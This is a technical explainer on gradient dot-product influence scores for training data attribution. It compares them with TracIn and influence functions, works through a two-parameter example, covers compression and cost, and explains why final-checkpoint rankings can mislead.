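# Gradient dot-product influence scores computed on a final trained model, and when their rankings mislead

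## What the score measures and why it is cheap

Gradient dot-product influence, usually shortened to Grad-Dot, estimates how much a single training example affects a chosen output of a machine-learning model. It is one of the simplest methods in training data attribution, the field concerned with such estimates. People use these scores to find mislabelled data, choose data for fine-tuning, and trace an unwanted answer back to the documents behind it. Grad-Dot needs the training examples and one copy of the finished model, but no record of the training run. This makes it a standard baseline, and Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) include it among the ten methods they test on language models in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*.

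A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called its parameters, θ. The loss ℓ(θ, z) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on an example z. The gradient of the loss, ∇ℓ(θ, z), lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step against the gradient. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved during training, and the final model is the one with the parameters left at the end. The query, q, is the input and output that someone wants to explain, such as a test image and its label, or a prompt and a language model's answer.

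Grad-Dot is then a single product of two gradients at the final model:

Grad-Dot(z, q) = ∇ℓ(θ, q) · ∇ℓ(θ, z)

The dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. A large positive score means that parameter changes that lower the loss on the training example would also lower it on the query, while a negative score means that they would raise it. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) call examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents, and these terms are still in use.

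### One step of training

The formula comes from a small thought experiment. Take the final model and train it for one more step, of size η, on the example z alone. The parameters move by −η∇ℓ(θ, z). For a small move, the change in the query's loss is roughly the query's gradient multiplied by the move, so

ℓ(θ, q) − ℓ(θ − η∇ℓ(θ, z), q) ≈ η ∇ℓ(θ, q) · ∇ℓ(θ, z)

The left side is the drop in the query's loss, and the right side is η times Grad-Dot. The error shrinks with the square of η, so the estimate works for the small steps of ordinary training. Pruthi and colleagues checked this on a 240,000-parameter network that classifies handwritten digits. The estimated and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978 across training steps and 100 test images.

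The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but most large models are trained with Adam or a related optimiser. These optimisers rescale each parameter's update using a running record of past gradients, so the step no longer follows the example's negative gradient. Pruthi and colleagues note that the formula should change to match the optimiser. Some later methods make this change, but the usual form of Grad-Dot does not.

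Grad-Dot describes a hypothetical training step on z, so the score is well defined whether or not the model has seen z before. A document that was never in the training set can get the same score as one that was there from the first epoch.

Grad-Cos uses the same gradients but first scales both to length one, so their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them and lies between −1 and 1. This discards the gradient norm, which is usually large for examples that the model fits badly. *Influcoder*, a 2026 paper on training a small model to imitate gradient rankings, adopts the cosine for the usual reason, to avoid over-weighting examples with large gradient norms. However, with the cosine, the one-step argument no longer holds as it stands, because a real step on a badly fitted example is long, whereas Grad-Cos compares examples as if every step had the same length.

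Self-influence is an example's score with itself as the query. For Grad-Dot, this is the squared norm of the example's gradient. Mislabelled examples tend to have high self-influence because the model fits them poorly, and a gradient step on one would lower that example's loss a good deal. Sorting a dataset by self-influence is therefore a common way to look for label errors.

### TracIn and the influence function

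Grad-Dot has two better-known relatives, and it is a simplification of both. TracIn, the method of Pruthi and colleagues, applies the one-step estimate to the steps that training really took. In its ideal form it adds up the drop in the query's loss at every step that used the example z. Since nobody stores the parameters at every step, the practical version adds up over a handful of checkpoints θ₁, …, θₖ, each weighted by the learning rate (the step size) in force at the time:

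TracIn(z, q) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(θᵢ, q) · ∇ℓ(θᵢ, z)

With only the last checkpoint in the sum, what remains is Grad-Dot times a constant, and a constant does not change a ranking. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *dattri*, a software library for data attribution, describe Grad-Dot in just this way, as TracIn with one checkpoint. (The score itself goes back to a similarity measure from 2019, which Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, built from gradients of the model's output and not of its loss.)

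The influence function starts from a different thought experiment. Suppose training has reached a minimum of the total training loss, and z now counts for slightly less in that total. The minimum shifts, and the query's loss shifts with it. The size of the shift depends on the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Up to sign and a constant, the score is

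Influence(z, q) = ∇ℓ(θ, q) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ, z)

In this form, a positive score means that removing z would raise the query's loss. The inverse Hessian shrinks gradient components along directions where the training loss curves steeply, because the rest of the data holds the parameters in place there. It stretches components along flat directions, where a single example can move the parameters a long way. *Under the Influence* (2026) writes the influence function as an ordinary dot product between gradients that have each been multiplied by H^(−½). Replacing H⁻¹ with the identity matrix gives Grad-Dot, which therefore treats the loss as equally curved in every direction, and this is false in a trained network.

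### Three questions under one word

All of these methods are meant to measure influence, but they define it differently. In their survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) note that some estimators rest on definitions of influence that are orthogonal to one another. The term covers at least three questions.

One question is how much a training example lowered or raised the query's loss during the actual training run. TracIn estimates this. If training uses one example per step, the scores from TracIn's ideal version, summed over all training examples, exactly equal the total fall in the query's loss over the run.

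Another, counterfactual question is what the query's loss would be if training had run without the example. Leave-one-out retraining answers this by training again from the start without the example, and the influence function is meant to predict the result. Pruthi and colleagues object to this question when a dataset contains copies or near copies, because deleting one copy may change nothing even though the copies together matter a great deal.

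The last question is how sensitive the finished model is to the example now. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that this is the right question when only the final model is available, and they propose further training, with and without the example, as the standard for answering it. Grad-Dot fits this question most naturally because it is derived from a step of further training.

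The three questions also need different kinds of access. Retraining takes the training algorithm and the budget to run it again, tracing takes checkpoints, and sensitivity takes only the final parameters, which are all that many people outside the company that trained a model have. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, another attribution library, point out that only the final checkpoint is accessible for open-weight families such as Llama and Qwen, so methods that need intermediate checkpoints work only on the practitioner's own fine-tuning runs. Needing only the final parameters is a good reason to use Grad-Dot, but the score doesn't answer the other two questions, though people often read it as if it did.

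### A calculation with two examples

A model with two parameters is enough to show how the three questions differ. Let the model be f(x) = w·x, with loss ½(f − y)² and parameters w = (1, 0). Training example A has input (1, 1) and target 2. Training example B has input (1, 0) and target 1.1. The query has input (1, 0) and target 1.5.

For this loss the gradient is the error, f − y, times the input. The model outputs 1 on all three inputs, so the errors are −1 for A, −0.1 for B and −0.5 for the query. The gradients are (−1, −1), (−0.1, 0) and (−0.5, 0). Grad-Dot gives A 0.5 and B 0.05, so it ranks A first. Grad-Cos gives A 0.71 and B exactly 1, so it ranks B first.

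Both rankings make sense. Grad-Cos ranks B first because B's input is identical to the query's and its gradient points in exactly the same direction. Grad-Dot ranks A first because the model already nearly fits B, so a training step on B would barely change the parameters. A step of size 0.1 on A takes the parameters to (1.1, 0.1) and lowers the query's loss from 0.125 to 0.08, a drop of 0.045 compared with the 0.05 that Grad-Dot predicts. The same step on B lowers the query's loss by just under 0.005.

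The influence function gives yet another answer at the same point. The Hessian of the summed training loss is the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and putting its inverse between the gradients gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 0.05. The query depends only on the first parameter. B alone fixes the value of that parameter at the minimum, and giving A less weight would move only the second one. (The formula assumes a model at its minimum, and (1, 0) is not one, so these two numbers illustrate the arithmetic and shouldn't count as a forecast.)

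If we now train on A and B together until the loss stops falling, the parameters settle at w = (1.1, 0.9), where the model fits both examples exactly and the query's loss is 0.08. Both training gradients are now zero, so Grad-Dot is zero for A and B. The influence function is also zero because H⁻¹ times zero is zero, and Grad-Cos is undefined because a zero vector has no direction. Real networks rarely reach this point exactly, but their loss gradients do shrink late in training.

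The other two questions still have answers, and the answers are not zero:

| Question about the trained model | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| How much did it lower the query's loss during training? | 0.257 | −0.212 |
| How much would the query's loss rise if training from (1, 0) had left it out? | 0 | −0.08 |
| What is its Grad-Dot score at the end? | 0 | 0 |

The top row applies to training that takes very small steps on both examples at once. Early in training, A raises the first parameter to about 1.32, towards the query's target of 1.5, and B then lowers it to 1.1. The two contributions add up to 0.045, the total fall in the query's loss over training.

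Retraining gives a different result. Without B, the parameters go from (1, 0) to (1.5, 0.5), and the query's loss is 0. Without A, they go to (1.1, 0), and the model's output on the query is still 1.1. A contributed most of the improvement during training, yet removing it makes no difference to the query. The zero scores are correct as measures of sensitivity, because further training on either example, or on both, would leave the model unchanged. But it would be badly wrong to conclude from them that B had no bearing on the query.

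The toy model is extreme in that it fits every training example exactly. At a minimum of the total loss, the training gradients must sum to zero, but each one is zero only if the model fits every example exactly. Large networks often come close to this on much of their training data.

### The bill for a million examples

Computing Grad-Dot takes one forward and one backward pass for each training example and for the query. Over a whole training set, that is roughly the work of one more epoch without the parameter updates. TracIn repeats this at each checkpoint, so ten checkpoints take ten times as much compute. Leave-one-out retraining for a million examples takes a million training runs. Even the sampled versions take many runs. To check a few methods on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned it 400 times on different subsets of the data.

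Another reason exact influence functions are infeasible is that they require the inverse of the Hessian. For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian has a billion rows and a billion columns, or 10¹⁸ entries. Every influence function used on large models relies on some approximation of the Hessian.

Storage is the harder problem for Grad-Dot, because each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. At 4 bytes per entry, the gradient of a billion-parameter model takes 4 gigabytes for each training example, or 4 petabytes for a million examples. There are two ways to avoid storing this much data.

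One option is not to store the training gradients. If the queries are known in advance, a program can hold their gradients in memory, go through the training set once, compute each dot product as it goes, and keep only the scores. Bergson offers this as a streaming mode, which handles arbitrarily large training sets with little storage and no lossy compression. However, later queries require another pass over the training set.

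The other way is to compress each gradient once and store the result for all later queries. Random projection does this by multiplying every gradient by the same random matrix G, which has far fewer rows than columns. If G has 4,096 rows, each gradient shrinks to 4,096 numbers, and the million examples take up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

Compressing gradients with a random matrix G preserves their dot products on average. For two gradients u and v, let G have d rows whose entries are independent random draws with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The dot product of Gu and Gv expands into a sum over pairs of entries, one from u and one from v. Each pair's product is multiplied by a random factor that averages to one if the entries come from the same position and zero otherwise, so the sum averages to u·v. Pruthi and colleagues use this argument to show that the compressed dot product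 is an unbiased estimate of the full one.

Each estimate still has some error. For nearly perpendicular gradients and normally distributed entries in G, the typical error is the product of the two gradient norms divided by the square root of d. With d = 4,096, the square root is 64, so the error in cosine similarity is about 0.016. High scores are reliable, but the order among examples whose gradients are almost perpendicular to the query's is mostly chance. The error also grows with the gradient norm, so with Grad-Dot, noise alone can move a badly fitted example up the ranking.

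Leaving out the Hessian helps here. The standard guarantee for random projection, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, covers distances and angles between a fixed set of vectors, which is all Grad-Dot uses. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lemma does not by itself cover scores that put an inverse matrix between the two gradients. Without damping (adding a small constant to the curvature matrix before inverting it), projection preserves such scores in general only if the projected dimension is at least the rank of that matrix. In a very large network the rank is typically close to the number of training examples, so a million examples would require about a million numbers each, rather than 4,096. Damping lowers the requirement, often by a lot.

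G can also be impractically large. For a billion parameters and 4,096 rows, it has about 4 trillion entries and would fill 16 terabytes. The structure of neural networks offers a way around this.

Most parameters of a modern network sit in linear layers, which multiply an incoming vector a (the activations) by a weight matrix W. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, then the gradient with respect to W is the outer product of g and a, a full matrix built from two short vectors. For two examples with one input vector each, the dot product of these matrices splits in two:

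(g aᵀ) · (g′ a′ᵀ) = (g · g′)(a · a′)

The layer's share of Grad-Dot is the similarity of the output gradients times the similarity of the activations, so it is zero if either similarity is zero. The shares of all the layers add up to the full score. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the right-hand side takes about 8,000 multiplications and the left-hand side takes nearly 17 million, but both give exactly the same result. Two examples score high in a layer when they activate it in a similar way and similar changes to its output would reduce their losses.

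For text, a document passes through the layer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so its gradient is a sum of outer products, one for each token, and the exact dot product runs over all pairs of tokens from the two documents. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, a library for large language models, work out when the shortcut of keeping the gradient factored still saves computation. The number of operations it needs grows with the square of the document length, whereas the full matrix is built only once for each document. By their count, for a 4,096 by 4,096 layer and documents of 512 tokens, the shortcut takes fewer operations for up to about four queries, after which the full matrix takes fewer. The library chooses between the two methods separately for each layer and operation, and both give the same scores.

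The factored form also avoids the oversized random matrix. Two small random matrices can compress the activations and the output gradients separately before they are multiplied, so the full gradient is never formed. The estimate of the dot product stays unbiased. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which traces lost safety behaviour back to training data, shrinks each side to 32 numbers, which gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers per layer. *LoRIF* (2026) also stores each layer's compressed gradient as a product of thinner matrices. At the most aggressive setting, this reduces a layer's 1,024 numbers to 64, and the attributions remain meaningful.

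The 16 gigabytes above assume 4,096 numbers per example for the whole model, but storing that many for each layer takes far more space. Liu and colleagues compress both sides to 64 numbers each, which gives 4,096 per layer, and the 7-billion-parameter model in their tests has 196 such layers. At that setting, a store of a million examples would need about 3 terabytes.

Liu and colleagues also timed Grad-Dot against EK-FAC, a widely used influence function that approximates the Hessian layer by layer from small factors. They ran both on four H200 GPUs with texts of 512 tokens. On a model with half a billion parameters, Grad-Dot processed 177 texts a second and EK-FAC 8.3 in Kronfluence, an older library that works with uncompressed gradients. In their own library, with gradients compressed for both methods, the figures were 613 and 337. At 110 billion parameters, the gap narrowed to 6.9 and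 5.6 because the forward and backward passes, which both methods need, take up most of the time. Grad-Dot still takes about a fifth less time per text at that size.

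## The last checkpoint against the whole training path

Grad-Dot keeps only the term of TracIn's sum from the end of training. How well that term represents the others depends on how loss gradients change as a model finishes learning. Charpiat and colleagues, whom later papers usually credit with Grad-Dot, saw a problem with these late gradients in 2019, which was one reason they built their own measure from a different gradient.

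### Why the original measure left out the loss

They came to the subject through a puzzle in satellite mapping. They had trained a network to align satellite photographs with maps of building outlines, but the maps in the training set were badly aligned. After each round of training, they used the network to re-align the training maps, then trained again. Three rounds reduced the median error, measured on hand-aligned images, from 18 pixels to 3.5. When they added more noise to the original maps and started over, the results were about as good.

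Their explanation is averaging. Suppose the same photograph appears n times, each time with a map shifted at random. Under squared loss, the network's best prediction is the average position, and the typical error of that average is smaller than that of a single map by a factor of √n. Real photographs don't repeat exactly, so Charpiat and colleagues needed to measure how similar two photographs are to the network. They asked how much a parameter change that moves the network's output f on one input also moves its output on another. For a network with a single output, the answer depends on the dot product ∇f(θ, x) · ∇f(θ, x′), which involves no label and no loss.

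Grad-Dot brings the labels back in. With squared loss, the loss gradient is the error, e = f − y, times the output gradient, so

Grad-Dot(z, q) = e(z) · e(q) · [∇f(θ, z) · ∇f(θ, q)]

The term in brackets is the similarity from 2019, multiplied here by the two errors. Charpiat and colleagues objected to using the loss because, when labels are noisy, the errors left at convergence are mostly label noise that the network could not fit, so the loss gradient with respect to the output points in random directions.

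A photograph might appear twice in the training set, once with its map 5 pixels too far left and once 5 pixels too far right. The network settles in the middle, so its errors on the two copies are +5 and −5. Both copies are equally similar to any query, but Grad-Dot scores one as a proponent and the other as an equally strong opponent. Which is which depends only on the direction of the mapping mistake. These scores correctly predict the effect of one more training step, because more training on either copy would pull the prediction towards that copy's map. But they poorly explain where the network's accuracy came from, since the good prediction in the middle needed both copies.

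The training gradients sum to zero at a minimum of the total training loss, so the Grad-Dot scores of all training examples for any query also sum to zero, no matter how much training reduced the loss on that query. Ideal TracIn scores instead sum to that reduction.

Charpiat and colleagues use the same condition to derive that, around any input, the similarity-weighted average of the network's predictions equals that of the labels, so noise in the labels largely averages out. They estimate from the measured similarities that averaging cut the noise to about 2% of its original size. The same reduction would take 2,500 exact copies of one photograph. The output gradients of their finished network therefore still carried plenty of information about which training images belonged together, even though the errors on those images were mostly noise.

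### Gradients that fade at different rates

The problem remains even with clean labels, because the errors still shrink. In a two-class classifier with cross-entropy loss, the loss gradient is an output gradient times an error of size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. As p approaches one, the loss gradient approaches zero.

If all gradients shrank by the same factor, the ranking would stay as it was. They don't. Suppose that halfway through training the model gives the correct labels of two training images probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, and that both images are equally similar to the query. Their errors are 0.5 and 0.4, so one scores 1.25 times as high as the other. By the end the probabilities have reached 0.98 and 0.999. The errors are now 0.02 and 0.001, and the ratio of the scores has grown to 20. (The low-loss penalty, the tendency of such scores to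 rank well-fitted examples as uninfluential, has the same origin.)

Pruthi and colleagues measured how closely scores from the last checkpoint match scores summed over the whole training path. Their digit classifier was small enough for them to compute the gradient estimate at every training step, and they used the total as the reference. They then computed scores for 100 test images from saved checkpoints and correlated these with the reference. A single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the reference better than the last checkpoint did. More checkpoints improved the match, especially when they came from periods in which the loss was falling fast, and six checkpoints reached a median correlation of 0.889. The researchers attribute the last checkpoint's weaker match to the loss flattening late in training, which leaves small gradients.

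This result follows partly from how the reference total is computed. Steps with large gradients make up most of the total, so scores from a checkpoint in that phase will almost automatically resemble it. The experiment does show that scores from the end of training summarize the path poorly. It can't show that scores from the middle better predict anything other than the path total, because the reference uses the same gradient formula as the scores being tested.

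In an appendix, Pruthi and colleagues use this finding to recommend taking checkpoints where the loss falls steadily, and more of them where it falls faster. They suggest skipping the beginning of training, when the loss fluctuates, and expect checkpoints after convergence to add little. They warn that using only the final model could give noisy results.

The falling learning rate also reduces the weight of late checkpoints. The larger TracIn experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and trained for 270 epochs while cutting the learning rate in stages from 0.1 to 0.0001. The 270th checkpoint therefore has a thousandth of the weight of the 30th in TracIn's sum, before accounting for its smaller gradients. A final-model score on that network would use only this last checkpoint, which contributes almost nothing to the TracIn score.

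Some recent work uses several checkpoints. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026), which presents a system for tracing predictions to training samples, uses three, chosen where the validation loss drops substantially. Yu and colleagues use eight in their language-model tests and weight each by its learning rate times the number of training steps it represents.

Other papers use the name TracIn for scores computed from the final checkpoint alone. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) includes such a baseline for image-generating models, using one checkpoint to save compute. *Gradient-Based Data Valuation Improves Curriculum Learning for Game-Theoretic Motion Planning* (2026) does the same with 5,148 planning scenarios, taking one dot product between each scenario's gradient and the average validation gradient. The scoring took only 46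 minutes on a single RTX 4080 graphics card. But a result reported for TracIn may be a result for Grad-Dot, and readers can tell only by looking up how many checkpoints were used.

### Mislabelled images at different stages

The best-known evidence for TracIn is a search for wrong labels that Pruthi and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10. They trained a network on the correct labels, then relabelled 10% of the 50,000 training images with the wrong class to which this network gave the highest probability, to make the mistakes plausible. They trained a 56-layer network on the corrupted set and sorted the images by self-influence, expecting the mislabelled ones near the top.

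The first fifth of TracIn's ranking, 10,000 images, included more than 80% of the 5,000 mislabelled images. Rankings were also made with influence functions and with representer points (a method that splits a prediction into contributions from training examples), and the first fifth of each included less than half. Correcting the labels found with TracIn also raised test accuracy more than correcting those found with either of the other methods.

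This is good evidence that TracIn can find wrong labels, but not that Grad-Dot can. The scores came from nine checkpoints, one every 30 epochs. By the end, the network had fitted 99.6% of its training labels, so it must have memorised at least 4,800 of the 5,000 wrong ones, and its errors on them had become small. A checkpoint from before the network memorised the wrong labels should expose them better.

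The scores also used only the last layer, where self-influence is the squared length of the prediction error times the squared length of the activations entering the layer. High scores therefore go mostly to images that the network fitted badly at some of the nine checkpoints. This is a good way to find wrong labels, but it hardly tests whether the method can connect one example to another.

Pruthi and colleagues ranked images using single checkpoints from epochs 30, 150 and 270, and counted the mislabelled images of each true class in the top 10% of each ranking. The mix of classes differed between checkpoints, with more deer and frogs at epoch 30 and more trucks at epoch 150. They think the network probably learns to recognise different classes at different times, and they take this as a reason to sample several checkpoints. Weighting all checkpoints equally worked about as well in the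 label search as weighting them by learning rate, so the exact weighting seems to matter less than including several stages of training in the sum.

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Hoogland, 2025) predicts that the influence of one sample on another can rise, fall and change sign during training, with sharp peaks when the model moves from one stage of learning to the next. Experiments on a toy model support this, and in language models the influence between tokens shifts at known stages of development. A score from one checkpoint measures influence only at that point in training. Summing scores across checkpoints can also mislead, because an example that helped early and hurt later can end up with a total near zero.

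### Predicting the loss of language models

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Training Data Influence of GPT Models*, compare Grad-Dot with TracIn on language models. They instruction-tuned models from the open Pythia family, which means that they fine-tuned them on a mixture of tasks phrased as instructions. Each attribution method then had to predict the loss on test examples at every step of five held-out training runs. Chai and colleagues report the squared error over all steps and a rank correlation at the final step. Averaged over five tasks, the results were:

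| Model size | Squared error, TracIn with 10 checkpoints | Squared error, TracIn with all steps | Squared error, Grad-Dot | Rank correlation, TracIn (both versions) | Rank correlation, Grad-Dot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.548 | 0.413 | 6.479 | 0.421 | 0.421 |
| 1 billion | 1.336 | 0.840 | 9.371 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
| 2.8 billion | 2.071 | 2.342 | 2.665 | 0.707 | 0.386 |

Grad-Dot's squared error is about 12 times that of ten-checkpoint TracIn at 410 million parameters and about 7 times at 1 billion. Nearly all of that difference comes from three language-understanding tasks. On German–English translation with the smallest model, the errors are almost equal, at 0.033 for Grad-Dot and 0.030 for TracIn. The gap is much smaller at 2.8 billion parameters, but Chai and colleagues trained that model differently, updating only a small set of added parameters, so its size may not be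 the reason.

Squared error is an awkward test of a ranking, however, because a method that gets every loss change wrong by the same factor can have a large squared error and still order the training examples perfectly. *Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023), which introduced this way of testing, found that TracIn often predicted loss curves with a reasonable shape but the wrong scale, because its formula leaves out the rescaling that optimisers like Adam apply. To make the comparison fair, Guu, Webson and colleagues rescaled TracIn's predictions by the best possible factor.

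The rank correlation, as Guu and colleagues define it, compares the predicted and actual order of the *test* examples by their final loss. A high value means that the method can predict which test examples will still have high loss after training. It doesn't show whether the method can identify the training examples responsible, either.

Even on this measure, the large gap at 2.8 billion parameters is suspicious. It comes entirely from SST-2, a task of judging whether film reviews are positive, where TracIn's correlation is 0.801 and Grad-Dot's is −0.801. In the other fourteen combinations of task and model size, the two methods differ by at most 0.005. The identical size of the two SST-2 correlations looks more like the result of a sign error than a real reversal, and with the sign changed, Grad-Dot's average would also be 0.707.

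Using more of the training path didn't reliably improve results in these experiments. At 2.8 billion parameters, TracIn had slightly worse squared error when it used every step than when it used ten checkpoints. Guu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model in short runs of 64 steps. On a task about causes and effects, the final rank correlation was 0.448 with ten checkpoints and 0.469 with all steps. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, both values were close to zero.

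Replacing the gradient estimates with the loss drops actually recorded during training did help, raising the correlations to 0.786 and 0.543. So in short fine-tuning runs, assuming that each step follows the plain gradient seems to reduce accuracy more than skipping most of the steps does. Grad-Dot makes the same assumption, and adding checkpoints would not fix it.

### Faithful to the path, but not to retraining

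A final-model score that agreed perfectly with TracIn would accurately record which steps lowered the query's loss, but it might not predict the result of training without an example. TracIn credits an example only with the change in loss at the step that uses it. Removing the example also changes every later step, and later steps may undo its effect or make up for its absence. In the earlier two-example calculation, example A received most of the credit along the path, yet leaving it out made no difference to the query.

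The same gap appears when training data repeats information. Guu and colleagues point out that ideal TracIn tends to credit whichever copy of an example came first in training, because little is left to learn from later copies. Retraining without that first copy might change nothing. The order of the data in a single run is also arbitrary, and Pruthi and colleagues remark that the checkpoint version of TracIn is in a sense better than the ideal one because it ignores that order.

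A newer method, MAGIC, follows an example's effect through later training by differentiating the query's loss backwards through the optimiser's actual updates. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested it in *MathaMAGICal* on small language models learning arithmetic. They removed sets of training blocks, retrained from the same checkpoint, and compared the predicted and actual changes in loss using the linear datamodeling score, a rank correlation in which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. MAGIC scored between 0.57 and 0.99 over short stretches of training, while a gradient dot product at a single checkpoint scored close to zero on the same retraining runs.

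Tracing the whole path predicted retraining far better than the single checkpoint did, but only over a short stretch of training. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the quantity that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4 to 0.5% a step until it overflowed, and 44.7% of the scores were not finite. After Lee and colleagues clipped the quantity to keep it finite, the agreement with retraining was only 0.17 to 0.22, which they could not distinguish from chance with 12 retrained subsets for each of two seeds.

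They also found that the rankings of individual blocks are specific to one training run. When they changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the new rankings of the same blocks had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the original ones. A ranking that is accurate for the current model can therefore be nearly useless for deciding which documents to drop before training the next one.

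Gradients taken at the end of training don't always give the scores that agree best with retraining, either. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied the epoch at which they computed influence functions and two related methods, and compared the scores with 50 retrained models. A later epoch sometimes gave worse agreement. They call this counter-intuitive and leave it as an open question. Epoch 5 was best for a small digit classifier but did poorly for a network trained on photographs. Unlike Grad-Dot, all three methods correct for curvature, so the result doesn't transfer directly. It still weakens the case for using the last checkpoint by default, though it gives no rule for choosing another.

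For some purposes, the number of checkpoints hardly matters. *Towards Faithful Data Selection* (2026) tests a gradient-based method for choosing a smaller training set, using between 1 and 20 checkpoints. With half of the CIFAR-100 images, a ResNet-18 network reached 61.8% test accuracy using one checkpoint and 61.9% using twenty, a difference well within the variation between seeds. With a tenth of the images, both gave 28.8%. Someone who only wants a good subset may be able to use one checkpoint and save storage and compute. But similar test accuracy doesn't show that the rankings agree, since two rankings can disagree about thousands of images and still select equally useful subsets.

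## The same few training examples returned for every query

Data selection can tolerate such disagreements, but someone who wants to know why a model called a photograph a cat looks only at the top-ranked training examples. *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the top-ranked example makes sense as an explanation of the kind that justifies calling an image a cat by pointing to similar training images of cats. The paper compared fourteen scores for choosing those images, including Grad-Dot, Grad-Cos and the influence function.

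### Three tests for the top of the list

Hanawa and colleagues used six classification datasets: handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs, questions sorted by the type of answer they call for, news articles sorted by topic, and two tables of numerical features. On each they trained a logistic regression (a linear classifier) and at least one neural network, which gave 13 combinations of dataset and model. They ran every test ten times, each time training a model on part of the data, drawing 500 test examples and scoring all the training examples against each one. They labelled each test example with the model's own prediction, so the scores were used to explain the model's answer even when it was wrong.

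The randomisation test checks whether a score depends on the model at all. Hanawa and colleagues ranked the training examples once with the trained model and once with a randomly initialised one, then correlated the two rankings. A score that compares only pixels gives the same ranking both times. Grad-Dot passed easily, with average correlations between −0.08 and 0.04. A score built from the model's gradients should pass this test easily, but some other scores failed it, such as similarity across all hidden layers of the digit network, which gave correlations of about 0.8.

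In the class test, the top training example must have the class that the model predicted for the query. For the subclass test, Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged the original classes into two, trained a model on only those two, and checked whether the top example came from the query's original class. If cats and frogs both belong to the merged class A, a cat should still bring up a cat. This test used only queries that the model classified correctly. The average success rates were:

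| Score | Same class | Same hidden subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-Cos | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Cosine similarity of the last hidden layer | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 |

Grad-Dot's overall average of 0.701 combines an average of 0.90 on the logistic regressions with 0.53 on the neural networks. The gap is wider when the models are split by test accuracy, with an average of 0.91 for the seven models below 85% and 0.46 for the six above it. On a digit network with 98% accuracy, Grad-Dot's top example had the right class for only 30% of queries, compared with 99% for Grad-Cos. When all of the top ten examples had to match, Grad-Cos still succeeded on 95% of queries and Grad-Dot on almost none.

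### One long gradient against a close match

Grad-Dot is Grad-Cos times the two gradient norms. The query's norm is the same for every training example, so the ranking depends on the training example's norm and the cosine. Hanawa and colleagues give a simple condition under which an unsuitable example beats a good match, whatever the match's direction:

‖∇ℓ(θ, match)‖ < ‖∇ℓ(θ, outlier)‖ · cos(∇ℓ(θ, q), ∇ℓ(θ, outlier))

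Even if a matching training example's gradient has the maximum cosine of one with the query's gradient, an outlier with a cosine barely above zero can score higher if its gradient is long enough.

Suppose the gradients of the query and a very similar training example both have length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.9, so the similar example scores 0.9. A mislabelled example with a gradient of length 40 scores 2 even if its cosine with the query is only 0.05, so it ranks first. A ratio of 40 is plausible. In a two-class classifier, if the model gives the similar example's label a probability of 0.98 and the mislabelled example's label 0.2, the errors are 0.02 and 0.8.

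The same outlier can outrank better matches for many queries at once. In a space with enough dimensions, one direction can have a cosine of 0.05 with as many as 400 queries whose gradients are all perpendicular to one another. Each query may have its own match with a score of 0.9, and the outlier still tops all 400 lists. Grad-Cos scores the outlier 0.05 and each match 0.9, so it ranks the match first. For a query whose cosine with the outlier is slightly negative, the outlier can instead have the most negative dot-product score.

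Hanawa and colleagues saw this pattern in a small CIFAR-10 network. Very few training images had extremely long gradients, but Grad-Dot and the influence function took their top examples from those few, for queries of many classes. Hammoudeh and Lowd call such examples "globally influential". (The low-loss penalty is the reverse of this problem.)

*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) measured this repetition for influence functions. Across 10,000 test digits, only 2,704 different training images ranked as the most helpful, and the model gave their labels an average probability of 0.17. The paper then divided each influence score by the size of the change that reweighting the training example would make to the whole model, which amounts to using a cosine. This raised the number of different images to 8,582 and the average probability to 0.93.

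In their experiment with surnames, a network correctly classified "Vasyukov" as Russian. As explanations for this prediction, the influence function returned Russian names that the network had misclassified as Japanese, such as Tokovoi and Bakai, while the normalised version returned Gasyukov and Tzayukov.

### Why the cosine finds the right class

The linear case shows where Grad-Cos gets its near-perfect score. Let r be the residual: the vector of predicted class probabilities, with 1 subtracted at the label. A logistic regression is a single linear layer with input x and output gradient r, so the earlier factoring for linear layers makes Grad-Dot equal to (r · r_q)(x · x_q). Grad-Cos splits in the same way:

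Grad-Cos(z, q) = cos(r, r_q) · cos(x, x_q)

A residual is negative or zero at its own label and positive or zero everywhere else. When two examples have the same label, no term in the dot product of their residuals is negative, so their cosine can't be negative. When the labels differ, the terms at those two labels are negative or zero, and they often make the cosine negative.

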